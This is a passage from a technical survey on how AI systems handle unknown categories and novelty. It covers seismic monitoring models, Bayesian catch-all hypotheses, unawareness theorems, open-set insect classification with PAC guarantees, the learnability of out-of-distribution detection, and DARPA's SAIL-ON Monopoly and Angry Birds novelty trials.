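NET-VISA is also limited by its input. It receives a list of arrivals rather than the recordings themselves, so a faint signal that the scanning software never marked cannot count as evidence. A later program, SIGVISA, works directly from the recordings. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) reports that SIGVISA finds many additional small events without a higher share of false ones, and reduces the average location error by a factor of four compared with existing systems. Its model extends closer to the raw data, but people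 still chose the physical quantities in it.

In principle, a program could extend its own vocabulary. Russell explains that BLOG models can learn numerical settings, such as the rate of events, from data using the ordinary rules of probability. Inventing new properties and relations is much harder, and in 2015 little was known about how to do it with a practical amount of computation. Open-universe models can therefore account for missing objects, but not missing categories, in the holiday program's list of omissions.

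### "Something else" as a hypothesis

One response to a missing category is to add an entry for everything nobody has thought of. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony discussed this as the "catch-all hypothesis" in *Scientific Inference* (1970). If scientists have proposed hypotheses H₁ and H₂, the catch-all C is the statement that neither is true, so the list is complete by definition.

The difficulty comes when evidence E arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H₁ becomes

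P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + P(E | H₂)P(H₂) + P(E | C)P(C)]

P(C) is the probability, before seeing the evidence, that the truth is something else. An analyst can choose a figure for it, and counts of past surprises may help. But P(E | C), the likelihood of the catch-all, is the probability of the observed evidence if the truth is something nobody has described. Nobody can calculate that probability, because "something else" makes no predictions.

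An invented example shows how much the conclusion depends on the likelihood assigned to the catch-all hypothesis, "something else". An odd pattern of arrivals has a probability of 0.02 if an earthquake caused it and 0.001 if it is noise. Before the pattern appeared, the probabilities were 0.50 for an earthquake, 0.45 for noise and 0.05 for something else. The data do not determine how probable the pattern is under the catch-all. If that likelihood is set at 0.0001, the probability of an earthquake rises to about 96 per cent. If it is set at 0.5, the probability of an earthquake falls to 28 per cent, and "something else" becomes the most probable explanation.

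The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed avoiding the problem by comparing only the hypotheses that make predictions. In the example, an earthquake is about 22 times as probable as noise, whatever the catch-all's likelihood. This ratio is enough to choose between the two explanations, but it doesn't show whether either should be believed, which an analyst also needs to know when deciding whether to alert a government.

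Engineers often give a catch-all a broad, flat distribution so that they can calculate with it. NET-VISA does something like this with false arrivals. Their directions are uniformly distributed, and their strengths follow a uniform distribution one time in ten. This works well for stray noise, but it turns "something else" into another specific hypothesis, that unexplained arrivals are scattered evenly and independently. Coda arrivals did not fit that hypothesis because they clustered behind other arrivals, so they needed their own category.

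### Why a fixed list of states has no room for unawareness

Economists' models of knowledge have a problem similar to that of the catch-all. They usually represent uncertainty as a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. In these models, a person knows something if it is true in every state that person considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that such a model cannot describe someone who knows some things but has never thought of others.

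They start from three conditions that seem to follow from what unawareness means:

- If you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
- You never know that you are unaware of some particular thing.
- If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

A common further assumption is that people know whatever is true in every state. Now suppose an analyst is unaware of coda arrivals. By the third condition, she is also unaware of that unawareness. The first condition then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know of her unawareness. But by the second condition, there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of coda arrivals. Her not knowing this is therefore true in every state, so she must know that she doesn't know it. This contradiction means that there is no state in which she is unaware of anything.

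Dropping the further assumption doesn't help much. If people still know the logical consequences of what they know, the theorem implies that anyone unaware of one thing knows nothing.

The theorem also applies to open-universe models if they are used to represent unawareness in this way. BLOG can describe infinitely many possible worlds, but these worlds form one fixed set and all use the same vocabulary. The theorem shows that adding states to a list is not a way to represent what the list leaves out. It concerns what a model can represent rather than how well a system performs, so it does not show that a machine must fail when it meets something new.

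### Richer models and growing awareness

*Interactive Unawareness* (2006), by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, avoids the contradiction by replacing the single set of states with several, ordered from poorer vocabularies to richer ones. The unaware analyst reasons in a set of states whose descriptions don't mention coda arrivals. Even the trivial statement "this is a coda arrival or it is not" has no meaning in that set, so she doesn't know it. She can therefore know every truth that her vocabulary expresses while remaining unaware of the rest.

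These models can describe exactly what someone else is unaware of. They could describe MYCIN, for example, as reasoning in a set of states without death, while the physician reasons in a richer set that includes it. But whoever writes the model must already have the richer vocabulary. An engineer could use such a model to record deliberate omissions from a system, but not to list what the engineer has also failed to think of.

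Ordinary Bayesian revision can rule out possibilities or change their weights, but it cannot add one that was missing. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013) that when someone thinks of a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. For example, an analyst might give a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.4 to noise, then learn of a third possible cause and give it 0.2. The first two probabilities would fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule doesn't determine what probability the new possibility should have.

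But the ratio should not always stay the same. Suppose the analyst based the 0.6 on an old list of events, then discovers coda arrivals and realises that many of the small events on the list were probably codas. This gives her a reason to lower the probability of an event by more than the probability of noise. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticized Karni and Vierø's rule on these grounds, because a new possibility can change how a person interprets the evidence for the old ones. The rule is more plausible when the new possibility has no bearing on the others.

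In a later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø also allow a person to expect surprises by assigning some probability to outcomes that nobody can yet describe. That probability could justify caution, such as keeping money in reserve or having analysts check a program's results. But to decide whether such caution is worthwhile, the person also has to judge how good or bad an indescribable outcome would be.

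## Stream insects that a classifier was never shown

In Karni and Vierø's later model, a person can expect surprises without being able to describe them. Biologists who survey streams routinely expect such surprises, because they know their nets will bring up species missing from their lists. Around 2010, a group at Oregon State University built an image classifier for these surveys. It was accurate on the insects it was trained on, but a real stream contains many others.

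Dietterich, who worked on the project, describes a procedure in which a surveyor nets insects and photographs them in a laboratory, and the classifier identifies each one. The number of each kind indicates which pollutants have been in the water. To train the classifier, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (named groups, such as species or genera). The classifier was about 90 per cent accurate on those taxa.

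About 1,200 species of freshwater insects live in the United States, and about 76,000 worldwide. If each of the classifier's taxa were a single species, it would have covered 4.5 per cent of the American species. It probably covered a larger share of the insects in a typical net, since common species turn up more often. But nets also bring up leaves and rubbish, which belong to none of the classifier's taxa.

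In 2011 the group estimated that the classifier would have an equal error rate of 20 per cent when rejecting specimens from outside its 54 taxa. This means that, with the rejection threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it would accept 20 per cent of novel specimens as known and reject 20 per cent of known specimens as novel. With 900 known insects and 100 novel ones, it would accept 20 of the novel insects and reject 180 of the known ones.

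Lin, Larios and Lytle (2011) point out in *Fine-Grained Recognition for Arthropod Field Surveys* that somebody has to identify the rejected specimens by hand. In this example, an expert would have to examine 260 insects to find 80 novel ones, and 20 others would still be counted under the wrong name. Dietterich concludes that the classifier was not usable until somebody dealt with novel categories.

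### Fifty-four answers and no others

A classifier without a rejection rule has to assign every photograph to one of its known classes. A modern neural network does this by computing a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula then converts the logits ℓ₁ to ℓ₅₄ into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(ℓₖ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₅₄)]

The 54 probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a fifty-fifth taxon. The classifier therefore makes the closed-world assumption, treating an unlisted taxon as nonexistent, just as Reiter's airline database treated an unlisted flight. It also draws a positive conclusion from the assumption, because it assigns an insect that is a bad match for 53 taxa to the remaining one, even if that is a bad match too.

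In an invented example with only three taxa, a clear photograph of a known stonefly produces logits of 10, 6 and 5. An unfamiliar insect matches all three taxa much less well and produces logits of 4, 0 and −1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in both cases, so the network gives the highest-scoring taxon a probability of 97.6 per cent both times, even though that taxon is wrong for the unfamiliar insect.

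Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) warn in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* that such mistakes lead to incorrect scientific conclusions. For example, a polluted stream could appear clean if the classifier mistakes an insect that tolerates pollution for a stonefly that does not. As with MYCIN's bad advice about cholera, the error comes without warning, because the final count looks the same whether or not it includes insects the classifier was never shown.

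### Rejecting, open space and OpenMax

Open-category classification, or open-set recognition, is the task of assigning inputs to known categories while flagging those that belong to none. Two older remedies are to reject inputs when the classifier is uncertain and to add a "garbage" class for everything irrelevant. *Learning and the Unknown* argues that neither is sufficient. Rejecting uncertain inputs fails when the classifier has high confidence in a wrong label, as in the three-taxon example, where the network had 97.6 per cent confidence in its label for an insect that was not in its training data. A garbage class needs its own training examples, and if engineers fill it with leaves and rubbish, the network learns to tell leaves from insects, which doesn't help it flag an unfamiliar mayfly.

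In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem a geometric form. If a classifier describes each insect by a list of measurements, every insect is a point in a space, and the training specimens occupy only small parts of it. The rest is open space. Wang (2025), in *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions*, summarises open-space risk as the danger of confident predictions in regions that the training data do not support. Scheirer and colleagues measured it for a known class as a ratio:

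open-space risk = (volume of open space assigned to the class) / (total volume assigned to the class)

A classifier that separates two taxa with a straight line assigns everything on one side to the first taxon, however far it lies from the training examples. Nearly all of that region is open space, so the classifier's open-space risk is close to 1. Scheirer and colleagues reduced the risk by adding a second, parallel boundary, which confines the class to the slab between the two. Their measure gives every unit of open space the same weight, although novel species may well cluster close to known ones. A flat distribution for "something else" had the same weakness in nuclear-test monitoring.

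OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, adapted the idea to deep networks. It computes the average activation for each known class and records how far correctly classified training images typically lie from that average. If a new image lies unusually far from a class's average, OpenMax lowers the score of that class and transfers the difference to an extra class called "unknown". The probabilities of all the classes, including "unknown", then add up to 1. Liu and colleagues object that such methods offer no direct control over the share of novel items they catch, and no guarantee about it.

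### An elephant with wings

OpenMax assumes that a novel object produces activations far from those of known objects. Dietterich reports an experiment by Risheek Garrepalli that casts doubt on this. Garrepalli used 80 classes of everyday images as known and 20 as novel, then compared several ways of scoring how anomalous an image was. Each method was measured by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen novel image higher than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing would give 0.5.

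| Anomaly score based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.72 |
| Spread of the predicted probabilities (entropy) | 0.68 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.67 |
| Largest probability when each class has its own yes-or-no output | 0.63 |
| Isolation Forest, an outlier detector, on the network's features | 0.51 |
| Local Outlier Factor, based on distances to neighbours | 0.44 |

The two methods that look for outliers did no better than guessing. The best method treats an image as anomalous if its largest logit is small. In the three-taxon example, the largest logit was 10 for the stonefly and 4 for the unfamiliar insect, so a threshold of 7 would separate them even though softmax could not.

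To find out why outlier detectors missed novel images, Dietterich and Alex Guyer studied a network trained on six classes of images, with four other classes treated as novel. Training had pulled the known classes outwards from the centre of the feature space. The novel images were inliers, because most stayed near the centre and some landed among the known classes.

They proposed the familiarity hypothesis. A network learns features that respond to image patches useful for recognising the known classes. A novel object activates fewer of these features, so its logits are smaller. On this account, a network that has never seen an elephant flags one because the elephant's head fails to activate features the network has learned, not because of its trunk and tusks.

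To test the hypothesis, they blurred the object in each picture but not the background, and checked which features changed. If a feature's activation fell, it must have been responding to the object. They calculated how much each type of feature contributed to the largest logit. Features that responded to the object and counted in favour of the chosen class dominated the total. Vision transformers, a different kind of network, gave similar results. This is good evidence of what makes up the score, at least in the networks they tested.

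The network therefore misses extra features. An elephant with wings still activates all the elephant features, so the network classifies it as an elephant. The opposite mistake occurs when something hides familiar features. An elephant half behind a tree may have a small logit and trigger a false alarm. In a stream survey, the classifier might accept a new species that looks like a known one with an extra pair of gills, and flag a common insect that lost its legs in the net as unfamiliar.

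Better training helps a classifier detect novel classes. Sagar Vaze and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier, carefully trained and scored by its largest logit, performs comparably to specialised methods, though novel classes are harder to detect when they are closer in meaning to the known ones. Dietterich's summary gives AUROC values of 0.73 to 0.91 for the largest-logit score, compared with 0.72 in Garrepalli's experiment. Dietterich concludes that detecting novelty itself, rather than the absence of familiar features, requires a measure of distance or a model of how features occur together.

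### Finding the missed insects by subtraction

Every method so far produces an anomaly score, and an engineer has to choose the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. To limit false alarms, the engineer can choose a threshold that only 5 per cent of known insects score above. Limiting missed novel insects is harder because it requires their scores, and nobody has a labelled collection of them.

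Liu and colleagues solve this with a second sample. Besides a clean sample that contains only known taxa, they use an unlabelled sample straight from the stream, in which a share α of the insects is novel. Let F(x) be the fraction of insects whose anomaly score is at most x. The fraction for the mixed sample, Fₘ, combines the fraction for known insects, F₀, and the fraction for novel ones, Fₐ:

Fₘ(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αFₐ(x)

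The two samples supply Fₘ and F₀. If α is also known, rearranging the equation gives the one quantity that nobody could measure directly:

Fₐ(x) = [Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)] / α

Suppose that 10 per cent of the stream sample is novel, so α = 0.1. At some threshold, 86 per cent of the stream sample and 95 per cent of the clean sample have scores no higher than the threshold. Then

Fₐ = (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = (0.86 − 0.855) / 0.1 = 0.05

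The threshold therefore misses 5 per cent of novel insects and catches 95 per cent. The same calculation for 1,000 insects looks like this:

| | Insects | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream sample (counted) | 1,000 | 860 | 140 |
| Known taxa (calculated from the clean sample) | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Novel categories (the difference) | 100 | 5 | 95 |

Nobody has to know which insects are the five. This avoids part of the difficulty with Shimony's catch-all hypothesis, because the unlabelled sample contains real examples of "something else" and a surveyor can work out their scores without describing them.

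The subtraction is fragile, however. If chance variation raises Fₘ from 0.86 to 0.87, the result becomes

Fₐ = (0.87 − 0.855) / 0.1 = 0.15

The formula divides by α, so an error of 0.01 in Fₘ has become an error of 0.10 in Fₐ. Ten additional insects fell below the threshold, and the calculation assigns all ten to the novel group, which has only 100 members. If Fₘ had been 0.85, Fₐ would have been −0.05, which is impossible for a fraction of a group.

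Errors in F₀ matter almost as much. If both measured fractions are within d of the truth, the error in Fₐ is at most

d/α + (1 − α)d/α = d(2 − α)/α

For α = 0.1 that is 19 times d. To know Fₐ to within 0.05, a surveyor has to know the other two fractions to within about 0.0026. A standard inequality gives the sample size needed for such accuracy, and this leads to Liu and colleagues' theorem. Their algorithm takes the highest threshold at which the estimated Fₐ is at most q. With probability at least 1 − δ, this threshold catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of novel items, provided that each sample contains more than n items, where

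n = ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

If q, ε and δ are all 0.05 and α is 0.1, a surveyor needs about 315,000 insects in each sample to be 95 per cent sure of detecting at least 90 per cent of novel insects. If α is 0.01, the surveyor needs about 35 million. The entomologists had 5,400 insects from 54 taxa.

The theorem covers the worst case, and much smaller samples often work. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with nine measurements per item and a target of catching 98 per cent of novel items. The table shows the average percentage it caught.

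| Share of novel items (α) | 100 items per sample | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| 0.10 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| 0.50 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

On six standard collections of real data, the false-alarm rate was between 3.6 and 26.9 per cent, and it was higher on images. The theorem holds for any anomaly detector, but one no better than chance would have to raise an alarm for 95 per cent of all insects to catch 95 per cent of the novel ones.

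### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on α, which a surveyor rarely knows exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper limit is enough, as long as novel items tend to have higher anomaly scores than known ones. But overestimating α causes more false alarms. In the worked example, raising α from 0.10 to 0.11 makes the same threshold appear to miss 13 per cent of novel insects instead of 5, so the algorithm would lower the threshold and send more ordinary insects to the expert. In the experiments, overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. If the surveyor underestimates α, the algorithm sets the threshold too high and the guarantee no longer holds.

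Surveyors can estimate α from experience or by identifying part of a sample by hand. They can't always get it from the scores because, as Dietterich (2021) notes in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the data do not determine α in general. For example, if 10 per cent of a sample is novel and scores differently from the known insects, the scores look the same as they would if 20 per cent were novel and half of those scored just like known insects. Later work by Liu, Dietterich and a colleague produced estimates that, under reasonable assumptions, are very likely to lie below the true α. But the guarantee requires an upper bound on α, and in 2018 Liu and colleagues had not found a method that ensures one.

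The other main assumption is that future novel insects will come from the same mixture of novel kinds as those in the stream sample, though their share of all insects may change. If a foreign species arrives next spring, the guarantee does not cover it. Liu and colleagues also exclude adversaries, who could choose novel inputs that the detector misses.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average detection rate across all novel insects. If a rare species makes up 4 per cent of them, the system could miss every specimen of it and still catch 95 per cent overall. That may be acceptable in a survey of stream life. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that where a single missed item is a serious threat, there are few options beyond collecting more data or accepting more false alarms.

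The method works on insects that are unknown unknowns to the classifier but not to the surveyor, who knows they are in the net and roughly how many there are. It still makes one closed-world assumption, that this sample contains every kind of novelty the system will encounter, in the right proportions.

### When more training data cannot help

Without the stream sample, the learner has only known insects to train on. Researchers usually call the task in this setting out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when it can succeed. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every situation it might face. A situation consists of a distribution of known items, a distribution of novel items and the share of each.

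Visual overlap between known and novel insects is one obstacle. Suppose half the known insects and half the novel ones look identical in photographs. If the share of novel insects is α, accepting all the lookalikes as known produces errors on α/2 of the sample, and rejecting them produces errors on (1 − α)/2, so accepting is better only when α is below one half. But α can't be learned from known insects alone. A learner trained only on them has to use one rule for every stream, and that rule will be the worse choice in some streams, however many known insects are in the training data.

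Fang and colleagues prove three impossibility results under the following conditions:

- **Any situation is possible.** The task is not learnable if the available classifiers include at least two that disagree about which inputs are novel.
- **Known and novel items overlap in at least one situation.** The task is not learnable if the share of novel items can take any value from 0 up to but not including 1, and, in that situation, some available classifiers come as close as desired to zero error on known items and some come as close as desired to zero error on novel items. These may be different classifiers, such as one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything.
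- **Known and novel items never overlap.** The task is still not learnable if three things are true: for every input, some available classifier would call it novel; the classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which limits how many ways they can divide data into known and novel; and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as known.

The last result is the most surprising, because a perfect dividing line exists in every situation it covers, yet a finite set of known insects isn't enough to locate it. A finite VC dimension is usually enough to make ordinary classification learnable, so learning to reject unknown classes is harder than learning to tell known ones apart.

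Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks and for detectors that use softmax scores, the task without overlap is learnable with a suitable network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. They also require a mild condition on how errors are scored. Digital photographs meet the finiteness condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but this helps little in practice. A black-and-white picture of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than 10³⁰, and with a single known class, the set of classifiers must include almost every way of dividing these versions into known and novel.

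Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that similar limits apply when a system only has to rank known items above novel ones, instead of making a yes-or-no decision about each item. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

These theorems show that a detector's success depends on something about the stream that can't be established from the known insects. They don't imply that a detector must fail in any particular stream. They are also consistent with the 2018 guarantee, because Liu and colleagues' algorithm is given unlabelled novel items and a limit on α.

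Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, investigated what that something could be. They first made the task easier by removing all limits on the classifier and letting the number of training examples depend on the situation. Even then, keeping known and novel items from overlapping was not enough to make the task learnable. It does become learnable if a gap of more than some fixed distance τ always separates the two groups. A system can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example, because no novel item could be so close, and it rejects fewer known items as it sees more examples. A suitable algorithm also exists if the two groups do not overlap and neither group's probability density can change too abruptly.

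Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and standard tests have such helpful properties. Fang and colleagues draw a related distinction between far and near novelty. Handwritten digits are far from photographs of animals and vehicles, and under suitable conditions a system can learn to reject them. When novel items resemble known ones, the groups may overlap and the task may not be learnable. A stream survey contains both kinds. A leaf is far from every insect and does not distort the count. A new stonefly does, and it may be very near a known one.

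### Models trained on almost everything

The Oregon State classifier had learned only what separated its 54 taxa. Broad training should remove much of this handicap if, as Dietterich claims, the modeled universe of a foundation model nearly matches the known one. Such training uses all available data, plus synthetic images and artificial variation such as rotation or simulated snow. A model with features for gills, wings and leg joints across thousands of species has a better chance of representing a species it has never seen.

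The theory gives a reason to think this could work. Garov and Chaudhuri note that known and novel data are often separated in the feature space of a suitably trained network, so better features may create the gap that makes detection learnable. But features computed from a photograph cannot separate species that look identical in it, so the surveyor needs a microscope or a DNA test to tell them apart.

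Dietterich gave this assessment in a talk, without an experiment to measure the gap. His claim is also about what a model can represent, while open-category classification also requires detecting that the right category is not among the options. In the medical tests of 2025 and 2026, models that did well on ordinary exam questions often failed to detect that the right answer was missing from the list, and GPT-6 Sol missed all 18 omitted diagnoses in its test.

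On this evidence, broad training is far from closing the gap for models that choose from a list. A model's vocabulary may include the missing disease, and the model may still choose the closest wrong answer. The evidence is limited, though, because the tests used text rather than photographs, and most of the 18 omitted diseases were rare and had close relatives on the list, which makes them near novelty, the hardest kind. The tests also don't show what would happen if engineers set a threshold on a broad model's internal features, as Liu and colleagues did with simpler detectors. Wang's 2025 review found that most methods for open-world learning still relied on rules of thumb such as confidence thresholds, without formal guarantees.

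Another option is to remove the list, so that the model can name any insect in free text instead of assigning a mayfly to one of 54 taxa. It might still give a new species the name of its nearest relative, and surveyors need to know how often that happens. Broader features could reduce the expert work needed to find out, because a better anomaly detector sends the expert fewer ordinary insects for the same guaranteed detection rate. Surveyors would still have to supply the limit on α and sample again when the novel insects in the stream change.

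## Monopoly games whose rules change during play

A classifier given a novel insect only has to flag it so that an expert can name it later, but a program that acts must keep acting while the world differs from its model, often with nobody to ask. From 2019 to 2023, the US defence agency DARPA tested programs in this situation in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty).

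In announcing the programme, DARPA (2019) quoted its manager, Ted Senator: "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game." According to TechWell's *Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Dynamic Environments* (2019), Senator wanted a system to first recognise that the world has changed, then work out how, adapt its response and update its model. The programme's results suggest that a system can adapt to a change without first recognising it.

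### Keeping the changes secret

Researchers had often written both the agent and the surprises that tested it, so they knew in advance what the agent would face. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introduction to open-world AI* how DARPA separated the two jobs. Ten teams built agents and six other teams tested them, with a firewall to keep the tests secret. Each agent also had to work in several domains, including Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, balancing a pole on a cart and recognising images.

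The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran the Monopoly tests. In Monopoly, players move around a board of 40 spaces, buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses and hotels there, which raises the rent steeply. The last player with any money wins. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the institute's simulator and its library of 45 to 50 changes, of three kinds:

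- A class change adds a kind of thing that the game did not have, such as a new type of building.
- An attribute change alters something about an existing thing, such as a rent, a price or a colour.
- A representation change alters how the game is laid out, for instance by scrambling the order of the spaces.

A small rule change can matter more than a larger one. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, share a colour, so a player normally needs both before building on either. If the evaluators recolour only Boardwalk, its owner can build on it at once, but if they give both properties the same new colour, a player can carry on as before. Adding a third die speeds up the game and also changes which spaces a player can reach on the next roll. A player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of reaching Boardwalk, two spaces further on, with two dice, but no chance with three,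 because the lowest total is three.

### How the evaluators scored a trial

Evaluators tested the agent described below in trials of 100 games against three baseline players, which they had programmed and which never adapted. In each trial, they introduced one change in one of the games and kept it for the rest. The agent's builders did not know what the change would be or when it would come. The agent had to adapt while playing, without a break for retraining, and signal once it was confident that something had changed.

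A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent gave no signal before the change and at least one after it. Evaluators also recorded how long the agent took to detect the change in these trials.

For performance, SAIL-ON's main measure was novelty reaction performance:

NRP = (agent's performance after the change) / (baseline player's performance before the change)

A second measure used only results from after the change:

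PTI = (agent's performance) / (agent's performance + baseline player's performance)

Suppose an agent wins 60 per cent of its games after the change, while a baseline player in the same position wins 50 per cent before the change and 20 per cent after it. NRP is then 1.2 and PTI is 0.75. The programme also calculated scores for the first tenth of the games after a change, to measure the immediate loss of performance, and for the last tenth, to measure how far the agent recovered.

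Both formulas compare the agent with a different player, so a strong agent that never adapts can score well. Comparing an agent's own win rates before and after a change is more informative.

### How one agent plays and revises its model

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe an agent that researchers at Arizona State University and Tufts University built for these tests. It makes no long plans, because a single roll or trade can ruin one. It looks one move ahead:

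1. It lists its possible moves and discards any that could bankrupt it, for example by leaving too little cash to pay the highest rent it might owe in the next round.
2. For each remaining move, it predicts the state of the game afterwards and adds up four amounts: the value of its unmortgaged properties, its expected rent income minus rent payments over the next five turns, the same balance over five circuits of the board, and the potential value of completing a colour.
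3. It makes the move with the highest total.

The agent's predictions depend on a model of the game, which holds values such as the expected rents, the number of properties of each colour and the probabilities of the dice. The agent assumes that each value stays the same until an observation contradicts it, much like the default rules proposed for the frame problem. It reads some values from the information that the simulator supplies and infers others from the results of its actions. If it sells a property for less than it predicted, it changes the sale price in the model. It scores every later move with the corrected values, so it doesn't need a separate procedure for replanning.

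The recoloured Boardwalk shows why this can work for a change that nobody programmed the agent to handle. To value a colour, the agent estimates the rent it could charge after buying and developing the whole set, then divides by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of properties in the set that it doesn't yet own. An agent that owns Boardwalk but not Park Place divides by 2. Once Boardwalk has a colour of its own, m is zero and the agent divides by 1, so it counts the full potential rent. The formula needs no rule about recolouring because it uses the set size currently in the model.

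A loaded die takes longer to discover, because any single roll is consistent with a fair one. The agent combines its prior expectation with its observations by means of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a set of probabilities. In effect, the prior acts like a number of imaginary earlier rolls. Suppose it is worth 60 rolls, ten for each face, and the die then shows 30 sixes in 60 real rolls. The agent's estimate for a six becomes

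(10 + 30) / (60 + 60) = 1/3

This is twice the probability for a fair die, and further rolls would bring it closer to the true rate.

All these repairs change the value of something already in the agent's vocabulary. A new rent, a new colour and a loaded die are known unknowns for the agent because its model has a place for each. The model has no entry for a new type of building, so class changes like this should give the agent the most trouble.

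### Winning without noticing

The independent evaluation supports this. For each column, the table gives the agent's result and the best result from any rival team, so the rival results may come from different teams.

| Kind of change | Level | Detected by agent (%) | Best rival (%) | Games won by agent (%) | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class | easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
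| | medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| | hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute | easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| | medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| | hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation | easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| | medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| | hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

Under hard representation changes, the agent won 81.6 per cent of its games but correctly detected only 32 per cent of the changes. Under hard class changes, it detected 48 per cent of the changes but won only 28.9 per cent of its games, barely above the 25 per cent expected of each of four equal players. A rival won 43.2 per cent in that condition, although no rival detected more than 24 per cent of the changes. Across the nine conditions, the agent's detection rate and win rate have a correlation of 0.17 and a rank correlation of −0.20. With so few conditions,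 neither figure shows a clear relationship.

One likely reason is that the agent takes much of its information from the current state of the game. If the order of the spaces changes, it can calculate rents from the new order whether or not it signals that the order is new. The baseline players don't adapt, so a change can also hurt them more than it hurts the agent. In three of the nine conditions, the agent won more often than in the ordinary game. With a class change, the agent may instead notice something unfamiliar on the board but have no term for it in the sum it uses to choose moves.

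The detection figures need some caution, since an agent that gave a false alarm in game 5 and a correct one in game 60 counts as having missed the change. The table also averages win rates across all trials in each condition, whether or not the agent noticed the change, so noticing could still have helped within a single condition. Because the evaluators kept the changes secret even after the test, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not explain what went wrong under the hard class changes.

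Even so, the results distinguish responding to a change from recognizing it, though "detection" can mean either. An agent that uses a new rent in its calculations has responded to the change, even if it hasn't concluded that the game is different. To cope, an agent has to base its choices on whatever the change affected, but it doesn't need to know that anything changed.

### Reversed gravity and magnetic wood

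*NovPhy*, the test based on Angry Birds, can be used to compare agents with people. Players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Researchers at the Australian National University combined eight changes with five kinds of task, such as rolling an object into a pig or making one fall on it. They recruited 47 people aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced players. Each person faced a given change in only four tasks, whereas each agent had 40 tasks per trial.

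The table compares the people with two of the eleven agents. DQN Adapt is a neural network that learns by trial and error and has an extra component for adapting to changes. The evaluators told it when each change had occurred. Datalab follows fixed strategies from an Angry Birds competition and detects a change when its success rate moves far enough from normal. The table's success rates cover the second half of the changed tasks.

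| Change | People: tasks passed (%) | DQN Adapt: tasks passed (%) | Datalab: tasks passed (%) | Datalab: changes detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95 | 79 | 37 | 65 |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 73 | 5 | 49 |
| An existing updraft becomes stronger | 78 | 56 | 3 | 44 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 75 | 10 | 42 |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
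| Gravity pulls upwards | 92 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78 | 45 | 8 | 43 |
| A storm starts after the first bird dies | 76 | 21 | 13 | 46 |

People correctly detected the change in 96 per cent of trials, usually in the first task where it appeared. DQN Adapt slightly outperformed people when the wood was magnetic, but only after many more attempts.

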